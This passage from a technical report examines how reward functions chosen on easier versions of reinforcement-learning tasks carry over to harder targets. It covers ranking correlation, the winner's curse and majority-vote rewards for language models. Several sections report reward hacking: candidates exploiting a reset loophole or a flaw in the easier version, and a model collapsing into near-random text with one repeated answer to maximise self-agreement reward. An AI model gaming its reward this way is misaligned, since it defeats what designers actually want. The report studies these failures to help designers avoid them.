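| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Best 16 from the grid world | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published algorithms | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

A search on a grid world, which takes little compute, therefore found bonuses that worked about as well as hand-designed ones on tasks that look nothing like the grid world. This is a success for a designer who only needs a good enough reward.

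It is weaker evidence about the ranking as a whole. The main text gives no correlation coefficient, and the 90% would be more informative alongside the share of programs below 400 cells that also did well. Thirteen of the best 16 programs are variants of a single idea, so they amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. Alet and colleagues had also used lunar lander to choose the formula that mixes the bonus with the task reward, so that task wasn't entirely new. They never tested the discarded programs on the harder tasks. They acknowledge that some might have worked there, but argue that such programs would be less general.

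The rankings probably carried over partly because these bonuses depend on what the agent has experienced so far, not on a particular key, door or distance, so they adapt when the task changes. The grid-world score was also hard to max out, so it could still separate good candidates that might all reach 100% on a success rate.

A similar approach has worked for curricula, the sequences of easier tasks on which an agent practises before the target. In *ACuTE*, Shukla, Thierauf and colleagues (2022) wanted a robot to collect two pieces of wood and a stone and make an axe from them. They searched for the best curriculum in a simple grid world, then converted each practice task into a matching one in a physics simulator, including the room size and the number of trees and rocks. With the transferred curriculum, agents performed better at the start of the simulated target task and needed less practice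 to reach a set standard. This held even when the simulator used a different learning algorithm from the grid world, an encouraging contrast with the results of Booth and colleagues. But the experiment did not involve choosing between rewards, and although it showed that a chosen curriculum helps, it did not show that a whole ranking carries over.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained agents with a large set of rewards on several difficulty levels of the same task and correlated the results. The closest studies compare a handful of rewards on two grid sizes, a few more on related tasks, thousands of rewards with different learners, and thousands of curiosity programs on unrelated tasks.

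Such a study wouldn't need an especially large amount of computation. Testing fifty rewards on the four sizes of Door Key, with ten agents for each combination, would take 2,000 training runs, compared with 1,560 in Metoyer's search. Agents would need a lot of training on the largest grid, 16×16, which Metoyer rejected as too hard even for a test task.

Metoyer's public search data, which covers 240 rewards on both DoorKey and UnlockPickup, could already partly answer this question. The paper uses the combined score to choose between candidates and doesn't report how scores on the two tasks correlate. With three agents per task, that correlation would be noisy, but it would use forty times as many rewards as the comparison of the six finalists.

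## How much does selection gain when the rankings agree only in part?

If reward functions that do well on the easier version tend to do somewhat better on the target task too, the top scorer there should beat a random pick on the target. The advantage depends on how closely the two scores are correlated, how many candidates there are and how noisy the scores are.

### The best of N candidates

Let x be a candidate's score on the easier version and y its score on the target, each in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) The simplest model assumes that x and y are jointly normal, so both follow bell curves and a single correlation ρ links them:

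$$y = \rho x + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

Here ε is a standard normal number unrelated to x. The designer picks the candidate with the largest x. The pick doesn't depend on ε, which therefore still averages zero, and the winner's expected score on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}[y_{\text{winner}}] = \rho\, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. If the agreement between the rankings comes as Kendall's tau, the normal model converts it by ρ = sin(πτ/2). The table gives the expected gain over a random pick, in standard deviations of the target score.

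| Tau | ρ | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

The tau values of 0.07 and 0.25 come from Booth and colleagues, who changed the learner rather than the task, so they are only a proxy for a change in difficulty. At a tau of 0.07, selecting from 16 candidates gains 0.19 standard deviations on the target task, which puts the winner ahead of about 58% of all candidates. A tau of 0.25 puts it ahead of about 75%, and a perfect ranking ahead of 96%.

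The expected gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. A designer would need nearly 3,000 candidates to double the gain from sixteen. The gain is also proportional to the correlation ρ. At a tau of 0.25, a designer needs about 170 candidates to match the gain from four with a perfect ranking. If ρ is negative, every extra candidate makes the expected result worse.

The size of a standard deviation in success rate depends on the target task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports one batch of eight rewards that Eureka produced for a simulated robot arm pressing a button. The agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Eight draws from a normal distribution span about 2.85 standard deviations on average, so one standard deviation is about 31 percentage points here. On a target with the same spread, picking the reward that ranks first of eight on the easier version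 would gain about 17 points at a tau of 0.25 and 5 points at 0.07. But on BlockedUnlockPickup, where the average success rate was below 1% for every kind of reward that Wang and colleagues tried, even a perfect ranking of sixteen rewards would gain only one or two points.

### A measured gain from selection

Wang and colleagues also measured how much selection gains when the rewards are tried on the target task itself. In each run, a language model wrote three reward functions, an agent practised with each for 500 episodes, and the best one was used for the full training.

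| Task | One reward | Best of three | Gain | Largest gain in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 58.3% | 92.3% | 34.0 | 40 |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 28.9 | 31 |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 8.5 | 7 |

The last column is $m_3$ (0.85) times the standard deviation of the results with one reward. The gain on UnlockPickup is larger than the model allows, so chance or the shape of the distribution must have contributed.

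A cruder model, in which each reward either works or doesn't, fits DoorKey better. If 58.3% of rewards work, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 92.7%, close to the measured 92.3%. The short trials therefore seem to have found a working reward nearly every time there was one. Selecting on an easier version of the task would probably do worse, because these trials kept the same task and only reduced the practice.

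### Noise and the number of seeds

So far x has been a candidate's true average on the easier version. In practice the designer trains k agents per candidate, each with its own random seed, and sees only their mean. If $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the true averages across candidates and $\sigma_n$ that of single agents around their candidate's average, the reliability of the scores is

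$$\lambda_k = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2/k}$$

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between rewards. The noise lowers the usable correlation from ρ to ρ√λₖ, so the expected gain becomes

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\lambda_k}\;m_N$$

Suppose ρ is 0.5, there are 16 candidates, and half of the variation between single agents comes from the reward. With one agent per candidate, λ is 0.5 and the gain is 0.62 standard deviations. With three agents per candidate, λ rises to 0.75 and the gain to 0.76. With ten, the gain is 0.84. Noise-free scores would give 0.88, so agents beyond the first few add little.

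(A tau measured between two sets of real training runs already includes their noise. A designer who starts from such a figure shouldn't apply the correction for the same number of seeds again.)

Every extra seed uses a run that could have tested another reward. The next table shows different ways to divide 48 training runs between rewards and seeds, again with ρ at 0.5. Its three columns use Wang and colleagues' estimates for DoorKey 8×8, KeyCorridor and Hopper.

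| Candidates × seeds | 96% from the reward | 50% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 1 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 24 × 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 16 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 8 × 6 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 4 × 12 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Testing as many rewards as possible, with one seed each, works best when a run's success depends almost entirely on the reward. When success depends almost entirely on luck, testing fewer rewards with about six seeds each works better, but no split gains much. Because the estimates are rough, the table can show whether to favor more rewards or more seeds, but not the exact split.

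The 96% also needs care, because the normal model overstates reliability when a few candidates are catastrophically bad. Hu and Tang (2026) found this in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, which studied language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small test. The failures create most of the variation, but the designer has to choose among the good candidates, whose scores are much closer together. Rewards on DoorKey probably behave the same way, so a high reliability there mostly means that one run is enough to distinguish a working reward from a broken one.

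Running several seeds matters more when some candidates are noisier than others. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that always picking the highest observed value can be unboundedly worse than the best possible rule, even if the noise is unbiased. Suppose one reward reliably gives 60% success, while fifteen others average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. With one run each, the reliable reward comes first less than 0.5% of the time, because at least one of the others almost always scores above 60% by chance. The paper's remedy is to subtract from each score an offset that depends on how noisy that candidate is.

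### The winner's curse

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, because a candidate is more likely to come first if it was lucky. This is the winner's curse. In the normal model, only the fraction λₖ of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. The winner's score therefore overstates its true average on the easier version by

$$(1-\lambda_k)\,m_N\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2/k}$$

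With 16 candidates and both standard deviations at 10 points, the overstatement is about 12 points with one seed and less than 2 points with ten. Hu and Tang measured overstatements of similar size. When their models selected instructions on the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

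The reward search in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* provides direct evidence about rewards. The table compares the six finalists' search scores with their second-round scores, both averaged over DoorKey and UnlockPickup.

| Finalist | Search score | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no. 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES, no. 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES, no. 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
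| Random search, no. 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search, no. 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search, no. 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES finalists fell and all three random-search finalists rose, so the two groups swapped order. If the experiment had stopped after the search, no. 92 would have won, although four of the other five did better on fresh seeds.

Chance alone could produce drops of about this size. A search score has a random error of about 0.057, judging by how much the agents of no. 113 varied in the final evaluation. Many of the later CMA-ES candidates are similar, and if 60 of the 120 had been equally good, the highest of their scores would be about 0.13 too high.

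The rises don't fit this explanation. The random-search finalists were also the top three of 120, so their scores should have fallen too, though perhaps by less. Metoyer makes the same point but doesn't test whether the different seeds were responsible or how much noise the different types of processor added.

A third round tested the two winners with 20 new agents per task. No. 113 averaged 0.593, almost unchanged, while no. 57 dropped from 0.632 to 0.581. Their order flipped again, though the final gap is well within the noise. No. 57's second-round score was probably a little lucky too, since it was the highest of three close scores.

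An inflated score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, points out that the loss from a decision depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. A designer who picks the best reward is no worse off for believing it scores 0.70 when it really scores 0.60. In a search with several rounds, however, an inflated score can affect later choices. In Eureka, for example, a lucky early score could keep better rewards from being selected. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, but they didn't isolate it as the cause.

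### Ties at the ceiling

Extra seeds can't rescue a comparison in which the best candidates all succeed. The three rewards that practically tied on the 5×5 Door Key grid of Wang and colleagues scored 100%, 2.3% and 0.9% on the 8×8 grid, so a random choice among them has an expected success rate of

$$\frac{100 + 2.3 + 0.9}{3} \approx 34\%$$

The 34% is an average over three rewards, and the designer has one chance in three of picking the one that always works rather than one of the two that almost never do. A random choice among all five rewards would average 21%, so selecting on the small grid helped, but the expected success rate is still 66 points below that of the best reward. Training more agents on the small grid might separate the three, but that wouldn't help if it confirmed their current order there, which puts the worst of them first.

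Under the normal model, the gain shrinks as more candidates tie for first place. With 16 candidates and no ties, the gain is 1.77ρ. If the top four tie and the designer picks one of them at random, it drops to 1.20ρ. It is 0.76ρ when eight tie and 0.40ρ when twelve tie. The gain with twelve tied is less than half the gain from four candidates without ties.

Ties also make tau hard to interpret. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that tau can take degenerate values when two settings perform alike. A ρ converted from such a tau looks precise but mostly reflects chance.

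### Rare successes

On a hard target task, most candidate reward functions score zero and a few succeed, so the scores rarely follow a bell curve. This changes how much it helps to try more candidates.

Suppose one reward in twenty works on the target, with a success rate of 80%, and the others never succeed. The mean success rate across candidates is then 4%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. One easier version of the task ranks every working reward above every broken one. Another gives only a pass or a fail, and a quarter of all candidates pass, including all the working ones. Passing this second version has a correlation of about 0.4 with success on the target. The table gives the expected success rate of the chosen reward.

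| Candidates | Perfect ranking, normal model | Perfect ranking, actual | Pass or fail, normal model | Pass or fail, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22% | 15% | 11% | 11% |
| 16 | 35% | 45% | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 48% | 80% | 21% | 16% |

With a perfect ranking, more candidates help far more than the normal model predicts, because the main risk is that none of them works. That happens 44% of the time with 16 candidates but almost never with 100. With the pass-or-fail version, going from 16 to 100 candidates gains nothing, because the designer ends up with 25 passing rewards instead of 4, but one in five of them works in either case.

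Whether a designer should write more rewards depends on whether success on the easier version still distinguishes between the top candidates, and the correlation between the rankings doesn't show this on its own.

### When the top scorers are the worst

Under the normal model, a higher score on the easier version always means a higher expected score on the target. The model is most wrong when candidates exploit a flaw in the easier version that the target lacks, as A and B do among the ten invented candidates below.

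| Candidate (invented) | Easier version | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 2% |
| C | 80% | 60% |
| D | 70% | 55% |
| E | 60% | 45% |
| F | 50% | 35% |
| G | 40% | 25% |
| H | 30% | 20% |
| I | 20% | 10% |
| J | 10% | 5% |

The eight honest candidates are in the same order in both rankings, and tau for the whole table is 0.24, about the same as the better of the two values from Booth and colleagues. The normal model would predict a success rate of about 38% for the winner, compared with 26% for a random pick, but the actual winner, A, never succeeds.

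Noise doesn't cause this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a similar example with noiseless data, in which a decision maker sets the level of a treatment between 0 and 1. Suppose the true outcome is best at 0.6 and falls to zero at 1, but the decision maker's model has the wrong shape and ranks level 1 first, with a predicted outcome at 80% of the true maximum. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the model, just as more seeds on the easier version wouldn't lower A's score, because A does succeed there.

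Searching over more candidates makes the problem worse. If one candidate in twenty relies on the exploit and these candidates always rank above the rest, the chance of selecting one is 19% with 4 candidates, 56% with 16 and over 99% with 100.

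## Does the problem arise when language models are trained by reinforcement?

The problem does arise when language models are trained by reinforcement, in a slightly different form. A designer who trains a model on mathematics or programming often needs no shaped reward, because a program can check each answer, so the task metric can serve as the reward. But a model that never gets a problem right learns nothing from that reward, so designers try denser rewards or add easier problems. When there is no answer key, they can calculate a reward from the model's own answers. Each of these methods can work on easier problems and fail on harder ones.

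### One reward per response

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how text generation fits the framework of reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text so far. An episode is one complete response. The reward is usually 0 until the end, when the response gets 1 if its final answer is correct or its program passes the tests.

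A common way to learn from such rewards is to sample several responses to the same problem and compare them. If there are G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is its reward minus the average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Training then changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where x is the problem and π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model writes response y_i. If one response in five is correct, its advantage is 0.8 and each of the others has −0.2, so the correct one becomes more likely. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the gradient vanishes. The same happens if all five are right. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about one group of five in 200 produces a gradient.

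In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit and left their smaller models out of a set of graph problems because those models got none of 16 responses right.

### Four methods on a graph puzzle

Prakash and Buvanesh tested whether more elaborate methods could raise a model's score above zero. Their puzzle uses a star graph, which has a centre and several branches of equal length. The model is given a list of the graph's connections and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one particular branch. It can solve the puzzle by following a branch, going back if it reaches the wrong end, and trying another. The reward is 1 if the whole path is correct.

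They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO is the plain method described above.
- VinePPO gives each step of a response its own advantage.
- Progress Rewards also scores individual steps, but measures progress with a second model, called the prover, and adds the result to the reward for the final answer.
- Best-of-N-aware finetuning tries to get at least one correct response out of N, here eight, which should encourage variety.

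On a graph with three branches of length three, the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and it learned to solve the puzzle with all four methods. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, although each iteration took about five times as long. On a graph with ten branches of length ten, all four methods scored zero. A designer who picked VinePPO because it needed fewer iterations on the small graph would have gained nothing on the large one.

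The small graph also did not show a difference between the two methods that appeared at five branches of length five. Dr. GRPO solved that larger graph, while Best-of-N-aware finetuning stayed at zero.

VinePPO fails on the large graph because its step-level rewards depend on success. To score a step, it lets the model finish the response three times from just before the step and three times from just after. If V(s) is the share of continuations from point s that end in a correct answer, the advantage of step k is

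$$A_k = V(s_k) - V(s_{k-1})$$

A step that raises the success rate from one in three to two in three gets +⅓. On the large graph no continuation ever succeeds, so V is zero everywhere and every step gets zero. The formula has the same form as potential-based shaping with γ = 1, except that the potential comes from the model's own successes. A hand-written potential could reward the model for following a branch correctly even before any continuation succeeded.

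Progress Rewards has the same problem if its prover never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried two stronger provers, which solved the large graph about 65% and 85% of the time. These gave non-zero step rewards in roughly 50% and 60% of cases, but the model still scored zero, and its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A model may therefore fail to learn from a frequent signal, even one that comes from real success on the target.

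Best-of-N-aware finetuning can produce a gradient when every response fails, but this gradient only makes the failed responses less likely. On the five-branch graph it also led to repetitive text. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model kept the text stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. (Prakash and Buvanesh blame weights that grow as failure becomes more certain. By the formula they give, however, the weight on failed responses is always between 7 and 8 when N is eight. The lack of successful responses to pull the other way seems a likelier cause.)

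### Mixing in easier graphs

Dr. GRPO did solve the large graph, with the same reward, once half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of length five. But other easier graphs didn't help, as the results from Prakash and Buvanesh show:

| Graphs mixed with the large one | What the model learned on them | Large graph solved? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No |
| Two branches of length five | Try two branches, then answer | No |
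| Five branches of length two | Look up the answer in the list of connections | No |
| Five branches of length five | A search that also works on the large graph | Yes |
| All three kinds, in equal parts | A search that also works on the large graph | Yes |

In both failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Trying two branches is enough when there are only two, but rarely when there are ten. When the branches have length two, the model can find the middle of the path directly in the list, so it never has to go back and try again. Both strategies get full reward on the easier graph and almost none on the large one.

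Mixing in the right graphs probably works because the model learns to follow a branch and go back, which occasionally gets it to the right end of the large graph. Training on the large graph then produces a gradient too. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it directly. It fits the result for the weaker prover, which reached its 65% on the large graph after training only on graphs with five branches of length five.

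Practising on an easier version can therefore replace choosing a method there, but it has the same risk. If the easier version leaves out the hard part of the task, the model can master it with behaviour that doesn't carry over to the full task. The result for the mixture of all three kinds of graph suggests that unhelpful graphs do little harm as long as helpful ones are present. These results come from one small model and one artificial puzzle, and the researchers leave open whether they hold for mathematics or programming.

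### Rewards from a majority vote

A designer who has no answer key can sample many responses to a problem and treat the most common answer as correct. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses per problem and gave a reward of 1 to each response that matched the majority. They trained models on a benchmark's problems without the answers, then tested them on the same problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

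How far a designer can trust the vote depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives 15 independent responses, each correct with probability p. The majority is correct with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{15-k}$$

This is 79% if p is 0.6 but only 21% if p is 0.4. With 101 responses, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general point that more responses make the vote more stable but can't correct a wrong majority. (If there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common, so the vote can be correct even when the model is right less than half the time.)

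A designer who tries majority voting on easy problems may find that it works almost as well as an answer key. On harder problems, the same rule can reward mostly wrong answers, and training then makes them more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns reward and so gains a larger share of the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the proposition that, as training continues, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

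Results at different levels of difficulty are less alarming. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into its five levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% |

The gain fell from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest, but it was positive at every level. Wrong answers to these problems can be scattered over many values, unlike in the two-answer calculation. Zuo and colleagues report that early in training on AIME 2024, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. They explain that when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong responses still differed from it, so they correctly got 0.

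The 92% overstates how good the vote is, though. If the majority answer is wrong, every response that earns a reward of 1 is also wrong, and any correct response gets 0. The update for that problem then favours a wrong answer, no matter how many of the 0 rewards are accurate. We still have to explain why training on such rewards helps at all.

### How wrong votes can cancel out

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that errors on individual problems matter less than they seem to, because each training step adds up the gradients from many problems. They used the same responses to calculate one update from majority votes and another from true answers. After they corrected for the noise caused by which problems were sampled, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested.

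The explanation is that correct rewards on different problems push the model in partly the same direction, while wrong votes push it in unrelated ones. With B problems in a batch, the shared part of the update grows in proportion to B, but unrelated errors grow only in proportion to √B. The relative size of the error therefore shrinks as 1/√B. If somebody flips each true reward at random with probability ε, the expected update becomes

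$$(1 - 2\varepsilon) \times \text{the update from true rewards}$$

so even flipping 30% of them leaves 40% of the update, in the right direction.

Errors that follow a common rule don't cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine between the resulting update and the true one was 1.01 (1 means the same direction, and sampling error can push the estimate slightly above that). When they flipped the same share according to the length of the response, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by length, the update pointed slightly away from the true one. Majority voting could fail in the same way if a misconception leads a model to make the same mistake on many problems.

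They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes as the reward and tested it on problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66. Across all of MATH-500, training on votes raised the majority answer's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

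This evidence is of limited use for a target task that the model never solves. The researchers could compare the updates only on problems with both right and wrong responses, which were 164 of the 256 in a batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. On a problem with no right responses, the true reward gives no gradient, but the vote can still favour one wrong answer over the others. If the target task contains only such problems, there are no correct votes to outweigh the errors.

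### Collapse in longer training

Majority voting has a second weakness, which doesn't depend on the early votes being wrong. The model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every problem, since its responses then always agree. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult mathematics problems. For the first few hundred steps, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, just as the reward from voting jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

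On two other training sets, MATH and older AIME problems, majority voting matched the peak results of training on true answers. A designer who compared the two rewards on those sets could reasonably have judged them equal and chosen majority voting, which needs no answer key. On DAPO, majority voting reached only about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers before it collapsed.

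The collapse also happened on MATH, but only after more than two passes through its 12,000 problems, or over 1,500 steps at 16 problems per step. As with the bicycle that earns more by riding back and forth, the reward was already invalid on the easier problems, but short training ended before the model learned to exploit it.

Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a model collapses sooner on harder problems because agreeing with itself is easier than learning to solve them. To test this, they trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected the problems either by the model's success rate, which requires true answers, or by the share of its answers that matched its most common one, which doesn't. Both versions delayed the collapse well past where it occurred on the full set, and the model did about as well as when trained with true answers on all of DAPO.

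This test changed the number of problems as well as their difficulty. He, Zuo and colleagues report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that small training sets can prevent collapse even if all the model's initial preferences are wrong. Part of the benefit in the DAPO experiment may therefore have come from using fewer problems.

Another remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. The model then gains nothing by changing its answers to agree with each other. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and worked about as well as updated votes. In Wilson and colleagues' model, however, fixed votes were nearly as accurate as updated ones but produced much less of the useful update.

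### The same reward with different models

Results from one model do not reliably predict results from another. Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models and found that majority voting improved only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text. That model improved on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science but collapsed after 500 steps, and the other models did not improve. A reward for self-certainty, which is higher when the model is more confident in its own text, led to collapse in every setting.

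They also simulated wrong votes by replacing some of the true answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models did worse on those subjects once half the answers were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

The Llama results are consistent with the finding that wrong votes cancel within a single update, which held for Llama models too. But a long run consists of many updates, and small errors can build up. He et al. reach a similar conclusion about rewards that a model generates from its own answers or confidence. Under all of these rewards, accuracy rises and then falls, and when it falls depends more on what the model knew before training than on engineering choices.

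A model's prior training can change whether the reward works. Llama-3.2-3B benefited from majority voting only after Rahman and colleagues trained it on worked reasoning, and it benefited more if it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Booth and colleagues' warning about learning contexts therefore applies here too, and a designer who selects majority voting with one model has to check it again with each new model.

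### Random rewards and familiar problems

Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that training with random or incorrect rewards sometimes works as well as training with true ones. The effect is associated with Qwen models. Wilson and colleagues list it as a limitation of their own training runs, which all used a Qwen model.

One possible explanation is contamination, which means that a benchmark's problems, and perhaps their answers, were in the model's earlier training data. Wu and colleagues raised this concern in 2025. If the model has memorized the answers, training may improve its score by making it recall them more reliably, even if it learns no mathematics from the reward.

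The gradient measurements also suggest that the improvement comes from somewhere other than the reward. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison, the update from a random reward had no consistent relation to the update from true answers, however many problems were in the batch. (They measured this at a point in training where clipping, a common limit on how far an update can move the model, has no effect. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that clipping itself contributes.)

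If a random reward can raise the score on a familiar benchmark, that benchmark is a poor test for choosing between rewards. A worthless reward may do as well on it as a useful one and then fail on new problems, where the model has not memorized the answers.

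## How should the easier version be chosen and its verdict checked?

Before simplifying a task, a designer should check that the target gives no signal. Even if agents trained on the task metric alone almost always fail, trials on the target can still distinguish good shaped rewards from bad ones. Li and colleagues report results on ten tasks for a pair of simulated hands, where agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. On the same tasks, six search methods each tried up to 128 shaped rewards, and the best ones they found averaged between 64% and 92% success. Using an easier version of those tasks would have been an unnecessary risk. The check takes one trial on the target per candidate, and the agents that fail in these trials are useful later.

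### Setting the difficulty

If every candidate fails, the designer needs a version on which some succeed and others fail. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes a simple way to screen for one. Metoyer trained agents on seven tasks with two baselines, the task reward alone and the novelty bonus, using five agents for each, and took the better baseline's average area under the learning curve. A task could enter the search if this area was at most 0.85 after a million steps and at least one agent had some success by two million. For the held-out task, the area at two million steps had to be between 0.05 and 0.85.

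| Task | Intended use | Better baseline's area | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | Search | 0.195 | Kept |
| UnlockPickup | Search | 0.006 | Kept |
| KeyCorridor, smaller layout | Search | 0.855 | Too easy |
| KeyCorridor, larger layout | Held out | 0.053 | Kept |
| DoorKey 16×16 | Held out | 0.045 | Too hard |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Held out | 0.008 | Too hard |
| MultiRoom, two rooms | Held out | 0.961 | Too easy |

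Screening took 70 training runs, compared with 1,560 for the search. The limits are arbitrary, and three of the decisions were very close. The larger KeyCorridor passed with 0.053 and the 16×16 grid failed with 0.045. But an average over five agents on KeyCorridor has a random error of about 0.016, judging by how much the novelty agents varied in the final evaluation.

A baseline's score is also a poor guide to how the candidates will score. UnlockPickup passed the screening only because the rule had no lower limit for search tasks, but it was the more informative of the two versions. When Metoyer retrained the six finalists, 59 of their 60 agents solved DoorKey and 23 solved UnlockPickup. A designer who counted solved runs would have seen almost no difference between the finalists on DoorKey. It is therefore worth including a few varied candidates in the screening and choosing a version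 on which the better ones score near the middle of the range.

A designer also cannot rely on someone else's difficulty rating. The smaller KeyCorridor layout was too easy for Metoyer's learner, but Wang and colleagues got only 11.7% success on it without shaping after 3,000 episodes. The designer has to screen easier versions with the same learner and amount of practice that the comparison will use.

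### Listing what is missing

The designer should also write down what each easier version removes, then identify which terms in the candidates' formulas would behave differently if it were present.

| Missing from the easier version | What to look for in a candidate |
|---|---|
| Long distances | Rewards that the agent can collect while it waits |
| Long episodes | Bonuses for every step, and a discount factor that lets them add up |
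| Dead ends | Straight-line distance to the goal |
| Hazards | Penalties that never apply on the easier version |
| Ways to undo or reset something | Bonuses tied to a quantity that the agent can change directly |

This takes an afternoon of reading and no training. It can't catch a loophole that nobody thought of, but designers often know some of the hazards and loopholes in advance, and they should keep those when they shrink everything else. Metoyer likewise recommends putting expected exploits, such as the reset, into the environments used for the search. Testing a single reward with and without the reset took 40 training runs, so a designer could test a short list this way even if testing every candidate would take too many runs.

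Using several easier versions also helps if they are easy for different reasons. For example, one could be a small grid with every object in place, and another could be a large grid where the agent starts near the goal. A reward that does best on the first only because distances are short will probably do badly on the second.

The rewards on DoorKey and UnlockPickup show what a second task can add. The satiation reward came first on DoorKey, but its average over both tasks puts it behind the winners of both searches. An average can still hide a failure if the other score is high enough, so a designer who needs a reward that works everywhere should look at each candidate's worst score as well. (These two tasks weren't very different, since both consist of fetching a key and opening a door. Metoyer suggests adding tasks with several doors or with distracting objects.)

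### What a winning reward is evidence of

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) formally analyse how to use a reward in new situations. They treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in the environment the designer wrote it for. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the method's assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by their own true standard.

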